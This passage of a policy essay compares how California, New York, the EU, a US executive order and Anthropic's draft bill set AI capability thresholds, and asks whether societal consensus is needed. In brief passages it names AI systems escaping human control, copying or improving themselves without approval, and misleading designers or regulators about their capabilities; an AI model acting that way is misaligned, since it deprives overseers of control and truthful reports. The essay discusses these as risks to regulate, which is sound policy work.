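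New York's bill was narrower in one respect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Suppose a model had a 5 percent chance of contributing to an attack that killed 200 people. The developer could argue that the attack was foreseeable but not probable. It might then have to address the risk in its California framework but not be responsible for the harm under the New York bill.

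Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amended Act keeps the 72-hour deadline, but the maximum fine is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies can follow the rules more easily when the two states agree, but the reasons for where New York set its limit come mostly from California.

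### The European Union makes companies justify their own limits

The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the most capable general-purpose models and must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A developer whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold can still argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk.

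The European Commission, the EU's executive, can consider a model's size, its test results and how many businesses use it, as well as compute. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold. California's experts admired this flexibility.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The accompanying Code of Practice explains how a company can decide what level is acceptable. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code in 2025, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

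A company that signs the Code has to define "risk tiers" for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The company then describes how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, explains why this approach is adequate, and leaves a safety margin. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must not go ahead until it has dealt with the problem.

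For biological weapons, one company might set its highest acceptable tier just below the ability to coach a graduate through the laboratory work. Another might accept that ability if its safeguards were strong enough, and set its limit at the ability to replace a rare specialist. Both could comply with the Code if they justified their choices. However, the Code restricts which harms a company may leave out. For example, every signatory must assess harmful manipulation, which OpenAI's own framework omits.

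The Code also requires a company to state whether and how input from governments and other outsiders influences its decision to proceed. Like the similar promise in the Seoul commitments, this requirement does not oblige the company to give outsiders any influence.

The Commission can disagree with a company's conclusion. It can demand documents and, if they aren't enough, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the tests raise "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can tell the company to add safeguards. It can also require the company to restrict the model or take it off the EU market. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which it can challenge in the EU's courts. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026.

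The Commission can overrule a company on a particular model, which California can't do. But it has published no limit, so a company can't be sure in advance what the Commission would find unacceptable, and two companies with equally dangerous models may hold themselves to different standards. The EU does require a company to justify its standard in writing, which California's legislators didn't do for their own number. The company submits this justification to the Commission's AI Office, where officials can judge whether the reasoning is sound. The public may see only a summary, so the people exposed to the risk have to rely on the officials' judgment.

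### A threshold chosen by the director of the NSA

The US federal government chose a very different method in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. Officials would use the process to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

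The order also directed officials to design a voluntary scheme. A developer could ask whether its model was covered and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, and it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court.

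This is a real capability threshold, which neither California nor the EU has set. But it covers only cyber ability, so a model would not be covered for being able to coach someone through making a pathogen. Developers also can't look up the threshold, because the White House decided not to publish details of the scheme, which it had discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Semafor.

The scheme may not have been very voluntary in practice. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026), a policy consultant, reports that in the first two months the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected customers for two weeks. About 100 organisations had access to restricted models, and nobody had published the criteria for choosing those organisations. De Mooy suspects that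 companies cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

In June, a former White House staff member who had worked on the administration's AI strategy reached a similar conclusion in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that the order had in effect created a licensing system, and that nobody knew how to get a licence, not even the administration, which he believed had no standard for deciding when a powerful model was safe enough for general release. Until it had one, he expected officials to refuse every request. Semafor similarly suggested that there was not yet much of a method to keep secret.

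If they were right that there was no threshold that summer, officials were deciding case by case. That would have been worse than using a secret threshold, which can still be applied consistently, because two companies with similar models might get different answers for reasons unrelated to danger.

### Should a threshold be secret?

The best argument for secrecy concerns the tests. Suppose the NSA's benchmark used 20 unknown flaws in software that the government runs. Publishing them would give attackers a list of targets, and developers could train a model on them until the results were meaningless. Semafor adds that knowing early what a model can do could help the United States defend its networks and attack other countries' networks, and that the United States would want to keep this knowledge private.

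De Mooy accepts most of this. She considers security review before release reasonable in principle, and she would let the government keep its testing methods and specific findings classified. But she wants it to publish which kinds of capability make a model subject to review and what standard of evidence applies. American export controls have worked this way for decades. Officials published limits on encryption key length and chip performance, so companies knew which products needed approval, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

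Her proposal relies on the difference between a criterion and a test. The government could announce that a model is covered if it can break into well-defended networks without human help, without revealing which networks it uses to check. OpenAI has published a similar description of its Critical level. An attacker would probably learn little from a comparable statement by the NSA.

Export controls are a less helpful comparison on precision, because an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key, while a developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it. To predict whether a model would be covered, the developer would need to know roughly how hard the NSA's tests were, but a more exact description would reveal more about what the government can and can't defend. De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computing power or capability, backed by classified tests. Companies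 would then know whether to expect a review, though not its outcome. She warns that computing power alone is a poor guide, since later training can make a model more capable without pushing it over the computing threshold.

Publication would also let people contest decisions. De Mooy wants developers to receive a written explanation and be able to appeal to another authority, because nobody can effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. She would also have the government report each year to Congress and the public how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were. Semafor notes critics' argument that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars by secret methods.

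De Mooy's proposals also involve a value judgement. She wants the government to allow release if the review period runs out, unless it can cite a legal power to restrict the model and give its reasons. This protects companies from endless delay, which is expensive because, as Hyperdimensional points out, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. But if the tests were still inconclusive after 30 days, the public would bear the risk. Someone who gave more weight to a missed danger would want the model held back until the tests were finished. This is again a disagreement about C and L in the earlier calculation, and if a government publishes its rule, people can see which side it has taken.

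Security can therefore justify keeping the test secret. Keeping the criterion secret is much harder to defend, because it prevents the public from judging whether officials are worried about the right things. For example, the order's threshold covers cyberattacks, and people who are more afraid of a pandemic could object to that choice only because the order is public.

### Anthropic's draft bill

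In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had shown members of Congress its own draft law, a story summarised in The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The draft would let the government block the release of a model that it determined posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system that had escaped human control.

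Anthropic's draft uses California's figures but attaches a far greater consequence to them. In California a company must write about a risk to 50 people, while under Anthropic's draft the same risk could keep a product off the market. The figure needed little justification in a disclosure law but needs more here, and the reported account does not explain why Anthropic chose it. Reusing a figure that a legislature had already passed may simply have seemed safe.

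The word "imminently" may matter more than either figure. Suppose a model would probably lead to one additional biological attack in the next 20 years. In California that could well count as a foreseeable and material risk. But it is doubtful that the risk is imminent, and if it isn't, the government couldn't block the model however many people the attack might kill. Most of the dangers that safety frameworks describe are similar, because they depend on somebody deciding to misuse a model at some unknown time. A court might read the word more broadly, but a company wanting to release its model would have good reason to argue for the narrow reading.

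It is also awkward for a company to draft the condition under which the government could stop it. Anthropic would know better than most legislators how its models compared with the proposed limit. But the draft bill would also give the government a power that might be very costly to Anthropic and its competitors. A spokesperson defended the bill as "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. It would also require developers to test their models, publish the results and let independent evaluators routinely review the models.

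Anthropic gives no such figures in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. The two positions can be reconciled because a company can act on its own judgement, but a government that blocks a product needs a rule it can defend in court. Still, Anthropic is asking Congress to rely on numbers that the company doesn't consider the best guide to its own decisions.

The Business Times names no member of Congress who has introduced or sponsored the bill, and Anthropic wouldn't say how widely it had circulated the draft or how legislators had responded. The Trump administration had so far rejected calls for more oversight, although it had once shut down Anthropic's models without a published standard. A published numerical threshold, even an arbitrary one, would give a company something specific to dispute.

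### Who chose each line, and who can change it

| | Who chose the line | Is it public? | How can people challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Legislators chose the severity of harm; companies choose the capability thresholds | Yes, though companies may redact parts of their frameworks | By asking legislators to amend the law; the state can't reject a company's threshold for being too lenient |
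| EU AI Act and Code | Lawmakers chose the compute figure; companies choose what risk is acceptable | The Act and Code are; a company may publish only a summary of its criteria | The Commission can demand changes or withdrawal; companies can go to court |
| Executive Order 14409 | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials | No | The order provides no appeal |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic, subject to Congress | The main figures are known from news reports | Congress could change or reject it |

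The public has the clearest way to challenge a threshold in California, because people can see the figure and vote for those who set it. But the figure describes only how bad a disaster must be. California lets the developer decide which capability could lead to such a disaster, and that decision determines when the company must add safeguards. The EU also leaves the decision to the developer, but an official can object. A government chooses the capability threshold itself only under the executive order, and the public can't find out what that threshold is.

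## What would count as societal consensus, and what the public thinks

To say that a society agrees on a threshold, somebody first has to decide how many people must agree, how much they must know, and whether they must agree on the threshold itself or only on who sets it. Californians, for example, can vote out the legislators who defined a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties, but that doesn't mean they agree with the number.

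### Kinds of agreement

Suppose a government proposes to ban companies from releasing any model that could coach a biology graduate through making a pathogen. If consensus required near-unanimity, almost everyone affected would have to support the rule. Hardly anyone would then face a risk they had rejected, but a small minority could block every proposal. Companies would go on using their own thresholds until people agreed, so disagreement would favour them.

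A majority is easier to find, though there may not be one for any particular limit. Suppose 30 percent of people would accept no additional biological attacks, 30 percent would accept one every 1,000 years, and 40 percent would accept one every 100 years. The loosest limit has the most supporters. But if people vote on two limits at a time and choose the one closer to their own, the middle limit beats the strictest by 70 to 30 and the loosest by 60 to 40. A poll that asked only for first choices would not show these majorities for the middle limit.

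Both kinds of opinion may rest on very little knowledge. The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling to find out what people would think if they knew more. Organisers survey a random sample, give them balanced briefings, let them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. The result is informed opinion, but only among the few hundred people who took part, and everyone else may still reject it.

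People can also support the same rule for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) describes one form of this, an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religious and moral outlooks support the same principles of justice for reasons drawn from their own outlooks. Rawls distinguished it from a truce that each side keeps only until it is strong enough to win. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes a more modest form, in which people agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. This happens often, and it is much like how Americans with different ideas of death could accept the whole-brain criterion. Sunstein's version is closer to what a capability threshold needs. One person might support the rule on pathogens because it saves lives, and another because companies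 have no right to endanger strangers.

Sunstein also noticed that people can agree on an abstract principle and disagree about what it requires. Almost everybody would accept that AI companies should keep severe risks at a tolerable level, but they could still disagree about what level is tolerable.

Someone who thinks a limit is wrong may still accept it because a legislature adopted it fairly, as most losing voters accept an election result. This is agreement about who decides and how, and it can exist even if no two people would have chosen the same limit.

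Expert consensus is different from all of these. It is good evidence about facts, but experts are a small part of the population and may not share the public's values. On AI, they also disagree about the facts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites a large survey of AI researchers in which roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. Its own smaller survey found that the experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least worried. Better information might reduce the disagreement, although people who are already worried may be more likely to study the subject.

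### The 14-day limit on embryo research

After British doctors delivered the first baby conceived through in vitro fertilisation in 1978, scientists could study living human embryos outside the body, and no law limited how long they could keep them. The government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock for advice, and in 1984 it recommended making it a crime to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

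The committee's biological reason was that a line of cells called the primitive streak, which marks the future axis of the body, appears at about 15 days. Until then an embryo can still split into twins. But the members admitted that development is continuous and that no single biological stage requires research to stop. They thought that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to form, and the British Medical Association had suggested 14. Warnock later defended a limit in days partly because anybody can count to 14.

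Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 contains a criterion and a simple test for it. Researchers may not keep an embryo once the primitive streak has appeared. The law treats the streak as present by the end of the fourteenth day, so nobody has to examine the embryo to know whether a laboratory has broken the law.

The limit on embryo research never had near-unanimous support. Three of the committee's sixteen members opposed all research on embryos. In 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned it, but the bill ran out of time. In 1990, after five years of campaigning by scientists and patients, they voted 364 to 193 to permit research. Some supporters of the limit believed that an individual begins when the primitive streak forms. Others gave the early embryo little moral weight and wanted a rule that would keep the public's trust. People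 who believed that a person exists from conception did not agree with the limit, and at most accepted Parliament's right to set it. At least a dozen countries eventually adopted the limit in law or guidelines.

For a long time the agreement barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for close to 14 days. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Scientists now want to study the third and fourth weeks, when some miscarriages and birth defects originate. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a 28-day limit in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator backed the same limit in 2024.

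In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its own ban on growing human embryos in the lab beyond 14 days. It said that review committees could consider longer experiments in places with "broad public support", but not how to measure that support. When organisers brought together about 70 members of the British public in 2023, many were open to a longer limit if regulation stayed strict, but a group that small can't show what the country thinks.

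People who supported the 14-day limit on embryo research for different reasons now have grounds to disagree about extending it to 28 days. Those who think an individual begins with the primitive streak have no reason to accept the extension, while those who wanted to reassure the public can accept it if the public does. The same might happen with a capability threshold. People can easily agree to a limit that no model is close to reaching, and they may discover how little they agreed on when a company wants to release a model that has passed it.

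### "Dangerous" climate change

In the 1992 United Nations climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate, but they did not say how much warming was dangerous. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments, said in its 2001 report that science can provide essential evidence, but that decisions about what is dangerous are "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". For example, scientists can estimate how far the sea will rise at a given temperature, but they can't determine how much other countries should spend to keep a small island state above water.

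The limit of 2°C began as a rough guess. In the 1970s the economist William Nordhaus observed that warming of 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside its range of the past several hundred thousand years. He called his own method of choosing a standard "deeply unsatisfactory". Advisers to the German government made a similar argument in 1995, and the European Union's environment ministers adopted 2°C the following year. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, world leaders endorsed the figure as "the scientific view", a description that concealed the judgement the IPCC had left to politics. The convention's members formally adopted the limit in Cancún in 2010, where the chair declared a consensus despite Bolivia's objection.

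Small island states argued that 2°C of warming would destroy them and asked for a limit of 1.5°C. Governments then arranged two years of meetings with scientists, who reported in 2015 that 2°C should not be treated as safe and that less warming would be better. In the Paris Agreement that December, governments promised to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. They also asked the IPCC to study the lower figure, so the detailed comparison came after the decision. The IPCC reported in 2018 that coral reefs would decline by 70 to 90 percent at 1.5°C and by more than 99 percent at 2°C. This strengthened the case for the stricter limit among people who cared about reefs or about those whose livelihoods depend on them.

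Nearly all governments have agreed to the Paris limits, which is very different from agreement among nearly all people. Governments agreed partly because the wording lets countries that wanted different limits sign the same document. The agreement also lets each country choose its own emissions cuts, and those cuts have been too small to meet the limits. The United States has withdrawn twice. Governments can agree that warming of more than 2°C is dangerous without agreeing on who must prevent it. Similarly, AI companies can all promise to respect thresholds without agreeing that any model has reached one.

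### What surveys of the public show

An Australian survey comes closest to asking about an acceptable level of AI risk. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians expect AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Air travel carries about a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight and kills about 150 people a year. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, compares the risk of flying with experts' forecasts for AI and concludes that AI development is 4,000 times riskier.

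Four thousand times 150 is 600,000 deaths a year. Since AI is not killing that many people now, the figure makes sense only as an average over possible futures. A chance of about 1 in 13,000 each year that AI kills everyone would give the same average. Someone who says AI should be as safe as flying may never have thought about a small yearly chance that everyone dies. The AI equivalent of a flight is also unclear. It could be a conversation with a chatbot, the release of a model, or a year of the whole industry's work. The 94 percent is good evidence that Australians want AI to be very safe, but a regulator couldn't derive a threshold from it.

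American surveys give more evidence about where the public would place the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation, more like the oversight of medicines than self-regulation by the industry. A majority did not support developing human-level AI until somebody could prove it safe and controllable. The pollster's report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), describes a weighted sample of 2,000 adults surveyed online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The institute campaigns for regulation of this kind, so independent pollsters should repeat the questions.

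These respondents put the burden of proof on developers but did not say how strong the proof must be. "Proven safe" could mean a one-in-a-million chance of disaster or one in a hundred. The comparison with medicines also suggests that many of them would be content to let a regulator decide, since the public does not vote on acceptable side effects for drugs. They may want a trustworthy authority more than a say in the threshold.

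In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between broad approaches to AI. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most preferred measures for deploying AI safely to either an outright ban or no restrictions. The institute also tested whether these preferences held when the questions were worded differently. But someone who would accept light testing and someone who would keep most new models off the market could both choose safe deployment.

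Many other surveys measure worry. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 percent of 3,008 registered American voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6 percent named AI among their two most important issues, and a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high. Their low ranking of the issue doesn't mean they accept the risk, because they may think the danger is distant or that politicians can do nothing about it, or they may have answered without much thought.

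Campaigners can also overstate what a survey shows. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) says that "most" Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, but its own figure is 46 percent, which may still be the largest group if many people were undecided. Almost two-thirds thought AI was moving too fast.

Who is surveyed can affect the results more than what the respondents know. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members estimated a 50.5 percent chance, on average, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their average was 16.2 percent and their median 5 percent. People who attend a talk about AI risk are probably more worried than most, a limitation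 noted in the study. Both groups were estimating the probability of these outcomes, not how much risk they would accept.

To find a threshold, a pollster would have to ask a harder question, such as whether a company should be allowed to release a model that speeds up vaccine research but is expected to lead to one additional biological attack every 110 years, as in the earlier example. The pollster could give different respondents different figures to see where support falls. Many people would find the question strange, and their answers might change with the wording, but they would at least be weighing a particular risk against a particular benefit.

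### Asking people to deliberate

In June 2023 the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project worked with OpenAI to ask about 1,000 Americans which AI risks mattered most to them. According to the Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), participants saw pairs of statements, each describing a possible priority for keeping the public safe from AI. They chose the one they preferred from each pair and could add their own.

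The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* reports that participants cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. They also worried about misuse and about relying too heavily on technology that nobody understands. The method ranks risks, but a ranking doesn't show how much of each risk people would accept. Someone who ranks misuse above overreliance might tolerate one attack in a century or none. OpenAI took part as a "committed audience", which meant it had agreed to listen to the participants but had not agreed to do what they wanted. OpenAI's current safety framework has no threshold for overreliance.

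Belgium tried a slower method in early 2024, when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty randomly chosen residents met over three weekends to discuss Europe's whole approach to AI. They had time to question experts and change their minds, time that participants in the American exercise mostly lacked. But the subject was far too broad for the discussions to produce a capability threshold.

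### The Statement on Superintelligence

Some campaigners want to make public agreement a condition of building superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, who advised President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama. They almost certainly do not share one political theory, but they support the same policy, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein described.

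The statement requires expert agreement and public agreement as separate conditions. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, the public could refuse it because of its effects on work or on human control of society, and unconvinced scientists could stop it even if the public wanted it. Without both kinds of agreement, development would stop by default, whereas now it continues.

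But the signatories of the one-sentence statement don't explain how to tell when either condition has been met. "Strong" could mean 60 percent or 90 percent support, and the public could be people in the country where the developer works or in the whole world. The scientific condition may be just as hard to meet, because experts disagree so widely today. A supporter of the ban might welcome that difficulty, but someone who expects superintelligence to cure diseases would see every year of inconclusive debate as harmful.

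The institute's October poll found that 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A majority therefore supports something like the signatories' first condition. The poll can't show whether the second condition, public consent, will be met, because the technology doesn't exist yet and nobody has the evidence people would need to judge it.

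### The call for red lines

A month before the statement, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, released during the United Nations General Assembly. They urged governments to agree on international limits with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. Jackson and colleagues credit the call to the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

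The call's signatories want to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". They suggest possible limits, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but leave governments to choose. Near-unanimity is plausible for that limit, but less so for one on AI that improves itself, which several companies are openly trying to build. The signatories want governments to agree on the limits, much as in the climate negotiations, and give the public no separate part in choosing them.

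Scientists from China and the West had already tried to write such a list in Beijing in March 2024. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, set out its five limits. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, "unduly" increase its own power, "substantially" help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks that cause "serious" financial losses, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other limits. The scientists agreed on which harms to rule out, but the words in quotation marks leave open how much is too much, so two governments could sign the list with very different thresholds in mind.

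### How AI researchers divided

People can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on a limit, as one interview study illustrates. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

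The interviewers then asked whether there were any red lines that nobody should cross, or that "should trigger a big response by AI developers or governments". Their sample proposal was an international treaty against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously. The researchers were split over whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems.

One problem was how to word the limit. A forecaster said that the more concrete a red line is, the further it gets from the danger it is meant to prevent. A ban on scoring above 90 percent on some test of research skill, for example, would be clear, but a harmless model might exceed that score while a dangerous one fell below it. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or feared that enforcement would need unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was also a worry, because a limit set too early might block useful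 work and one set too late would be useless. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Crude rules do have an advantage, since even a clever company would find it hard to argue its way around them.

Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred it to fixed limits, often before the interviewer had raised it. Transparency is easier to agree on partly because it postpones the harder question of when automation has gone too far. Whoever reads the reports will still have to answer that question, with better information but probably less time.

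Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus among researchers in general. They invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to talk. One author devised the categories alone, and the team used Anthropic's model Claude to sort the researchers' positions for the charts.

A larger group of experts had been more favourable a year earlier. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society, who rated statements from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The average was 1.01 for having red lines at all, and 1.27 for pausing development if a model crosses one. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so they may not conflict. It is also easier to support red lines in general than a particular one. The surveyed experts agreed that companies and governments should justify their thresholds, but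 had no shared view of how.

The experts also seem to disagree about feasibility. In research cited by Raman and colleagues, almost 97 percent of experts thought it technically feasible to immediately halt development or deployment when a model breaches a threshold. The interviewed researchers worried about the harder problem of making sure that a rival has halted too.

### Who would decide, and what

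Schuett and colleagues also asked who should set thresholds. The experts firmly rejected leaving it to AI companies alone (average score −1.43) and mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that included governments, companies, academics, civil society and people affected by the risks (1.08). When asked whose views should inform the decision, they rated academic institutions 1.43, AI companies 1.12, the people most affected 1.04, and the general public 0.66, the lowest of the six groups listed. Some doubted that the public knew enough to contribute.

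That doubt is reasonable for the mostly factual choices in setting a threshold, such as which test to use, but anyone can have a view on whether a thousand deaths is a catastrophe.

The same project invited comments from the public through the website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Forty-five people took part in about two months, after publicity by email and on LinkedIn. Twelve stressed expert assessment and eight stressed consulting the public. The participants probably already followed AI policy, so they were unlikely to represent the wider public.

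Proposals for public involvement differ mainly in how much power they would give to the people who take part.

| Proposal | Who would take part | What they would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder panels, preferred by the experts in the 2024 survey | Governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | The thresholds themselves |
| Continuous engagement, urged at the OECD's discussion in Paris | The same groups and the general public | Nothing directly; they would inform whoever sets the thresholds |
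| Standing public forums, proposed by the Collective Intelligence Project | Members of the public | Depends on the powers each forum receives |
| Limits set by governments after deliberation, proposed by Raman and colleagues | Researchers, civil society and communities at risk | They would advise on how much harm is tolerable, and governments would decide |
| The Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public at large | Whether to lift a ban |

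A panel with real power would need a rule for settling disagreements. If decisions had to be unanimous, the companies' representatives could block any limit they disliked. If a majority were enough, whoever chose the members could largely determine the result. Representatives of organised groups also differ from randomly chosen citizens because they may not speak for people outside those groups. A patients' charity can speak expertly for people who need new medicines, but people whom no organisation represents are equally exposed to a pathogen.

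A random sample of citizens could make the choices that are mainly about values, such as how many deaths make a catastrophe, how often they would accept one, and whether a missed danger is ten or a hundred times as bad as a needless safeguard. Biologists and engineers would then work back from those answers to a capability threshold, as Koessler and colleagues propose. The citizens would need to hear from the experts first, because it is hard for them to judge whether one attack in a century is acceptable if they don't know how many attacks to expect without AI.

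*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also lists as unsolved the problem of turning what participants say into company action. Companies have little outside pressure to try. Even *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which grades companies on how they decide what risk to tolerate, gives credit for either consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators, so a company could earn that credit without asking any member of the public how much risk is too much.

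## Does the argument for requiring consensus succeed?

In a television interview broadcast in November 2025, Dario Amodei was asked who had elected him and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," he replied. Fortune (2025) reported that he was also "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* puts the complaint more harshly, accusing AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". The complaint relies on an argument with five premises:

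1. Setting a capability threshold means judging how much risk is acceptable.
2. Capability evaluations alone can't supply that judgement.
3. The risk falls on people who can't avoid it.
4. Nobody may impose such a risk on people without their authorization.
5. Only societal consensus can give that authorization.

Therefore, capability thresholds require societal consensus.

The first three premises need only small corrections. The fourth is too broad, and the fifth is false. A weaker argument still holds, and it counts against letting companies set thresholds alone.

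### Safeguard triggers and permissions

Crossing a threshold may lead only to closer study, so setting one doesn't always involve a judgement about acceptable risk. In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself would get more testing instead of stricter safeguards. A company that promises to test certain models more closely hasn't said that the others are safe. It has still decided which dangers it won't look for, but if that choice is wrong, it can correct it with a later test.

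Most thresholds do more than trigger safeguards. Under a safeguard trigger, a developer must add protections if a model can do something dangerous. Under a permission, the developer may release the model without those protections if the model can't. The trigger doesn't imply the permission, just as a rule that drivers must slow down in fog doesn't let them drive at any speed in clear weather. But companies often treat a threshold as both, and cite a finding that a model is below it as a reason for release.

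A company needs nobody's permission to add safeguards early, because it is mainly restricting its own product, and customers who dislike the restriction can usually go elsewhere. If it releases a model without safeguards, it exposes strangers to risks they can't opt out of. The decision to release without safeguards therefore needs outside authority much more than the decision to add them. But adding safeguards can also need outside authority if every developer blocks the same biology questions, because a vaccine researcher would then have nowhere else to go, and the restriction would in effect bind her as a law does.

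One threshold can serve as both a trigger and a permission if only one safeguard is available, but usually not if there are several. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 1,000. Classifiers that block misuse cost 1 and would prevent four fifths of the loss. Withholding the model would prevent all of it but would forgo benefits worth 20. The table shows the cost of each option plus the expected remaining loss.

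| Probability that the model is dangerous | No safeguard | Classifiers | Withholding the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 | 1.2 | 20 |
| 4 percent | 40 | 9 | 20 |
| 20 percent | 200 | 41 | 20 |

Using classifiers becomes the best choice at about 0.13 percent, and withholding the model becomes the best choice at 9.5 percent. A company with only one threshold would have to choose between these two. It could withhold every model above 0.13 percent, which would give up many useful models for little gain in safety, or do nothing below 9.5 percent, which would release the model in the middle row with no protection.

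Even with both lines in the right places, the public would bear an expected loss of 8 from that model, because classifiers don't stop everything. The company may lower either line on its own authority, but it has no right to decide for everyone else that this remaining loss is acceptable.

In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's policy, describes the trouble with using one list of thresholds and safeguards for several purposes. The old list was a recommendation for the whole world, a framework for assessing risk in public, and a way to make Anthropic's staff build safeguards quickly. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would have required a pause that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities,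 although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

His solution was to separate the three functions and drop the implied commitment to pause. He argues that it is easier to be honest about a risk when admitting it doesn't carry an excessive penalty. That is plausible, but Anthropic could also have kept the penalty and asked for someone who wouldn't bear it to make the decision.

### When the evidence is enough

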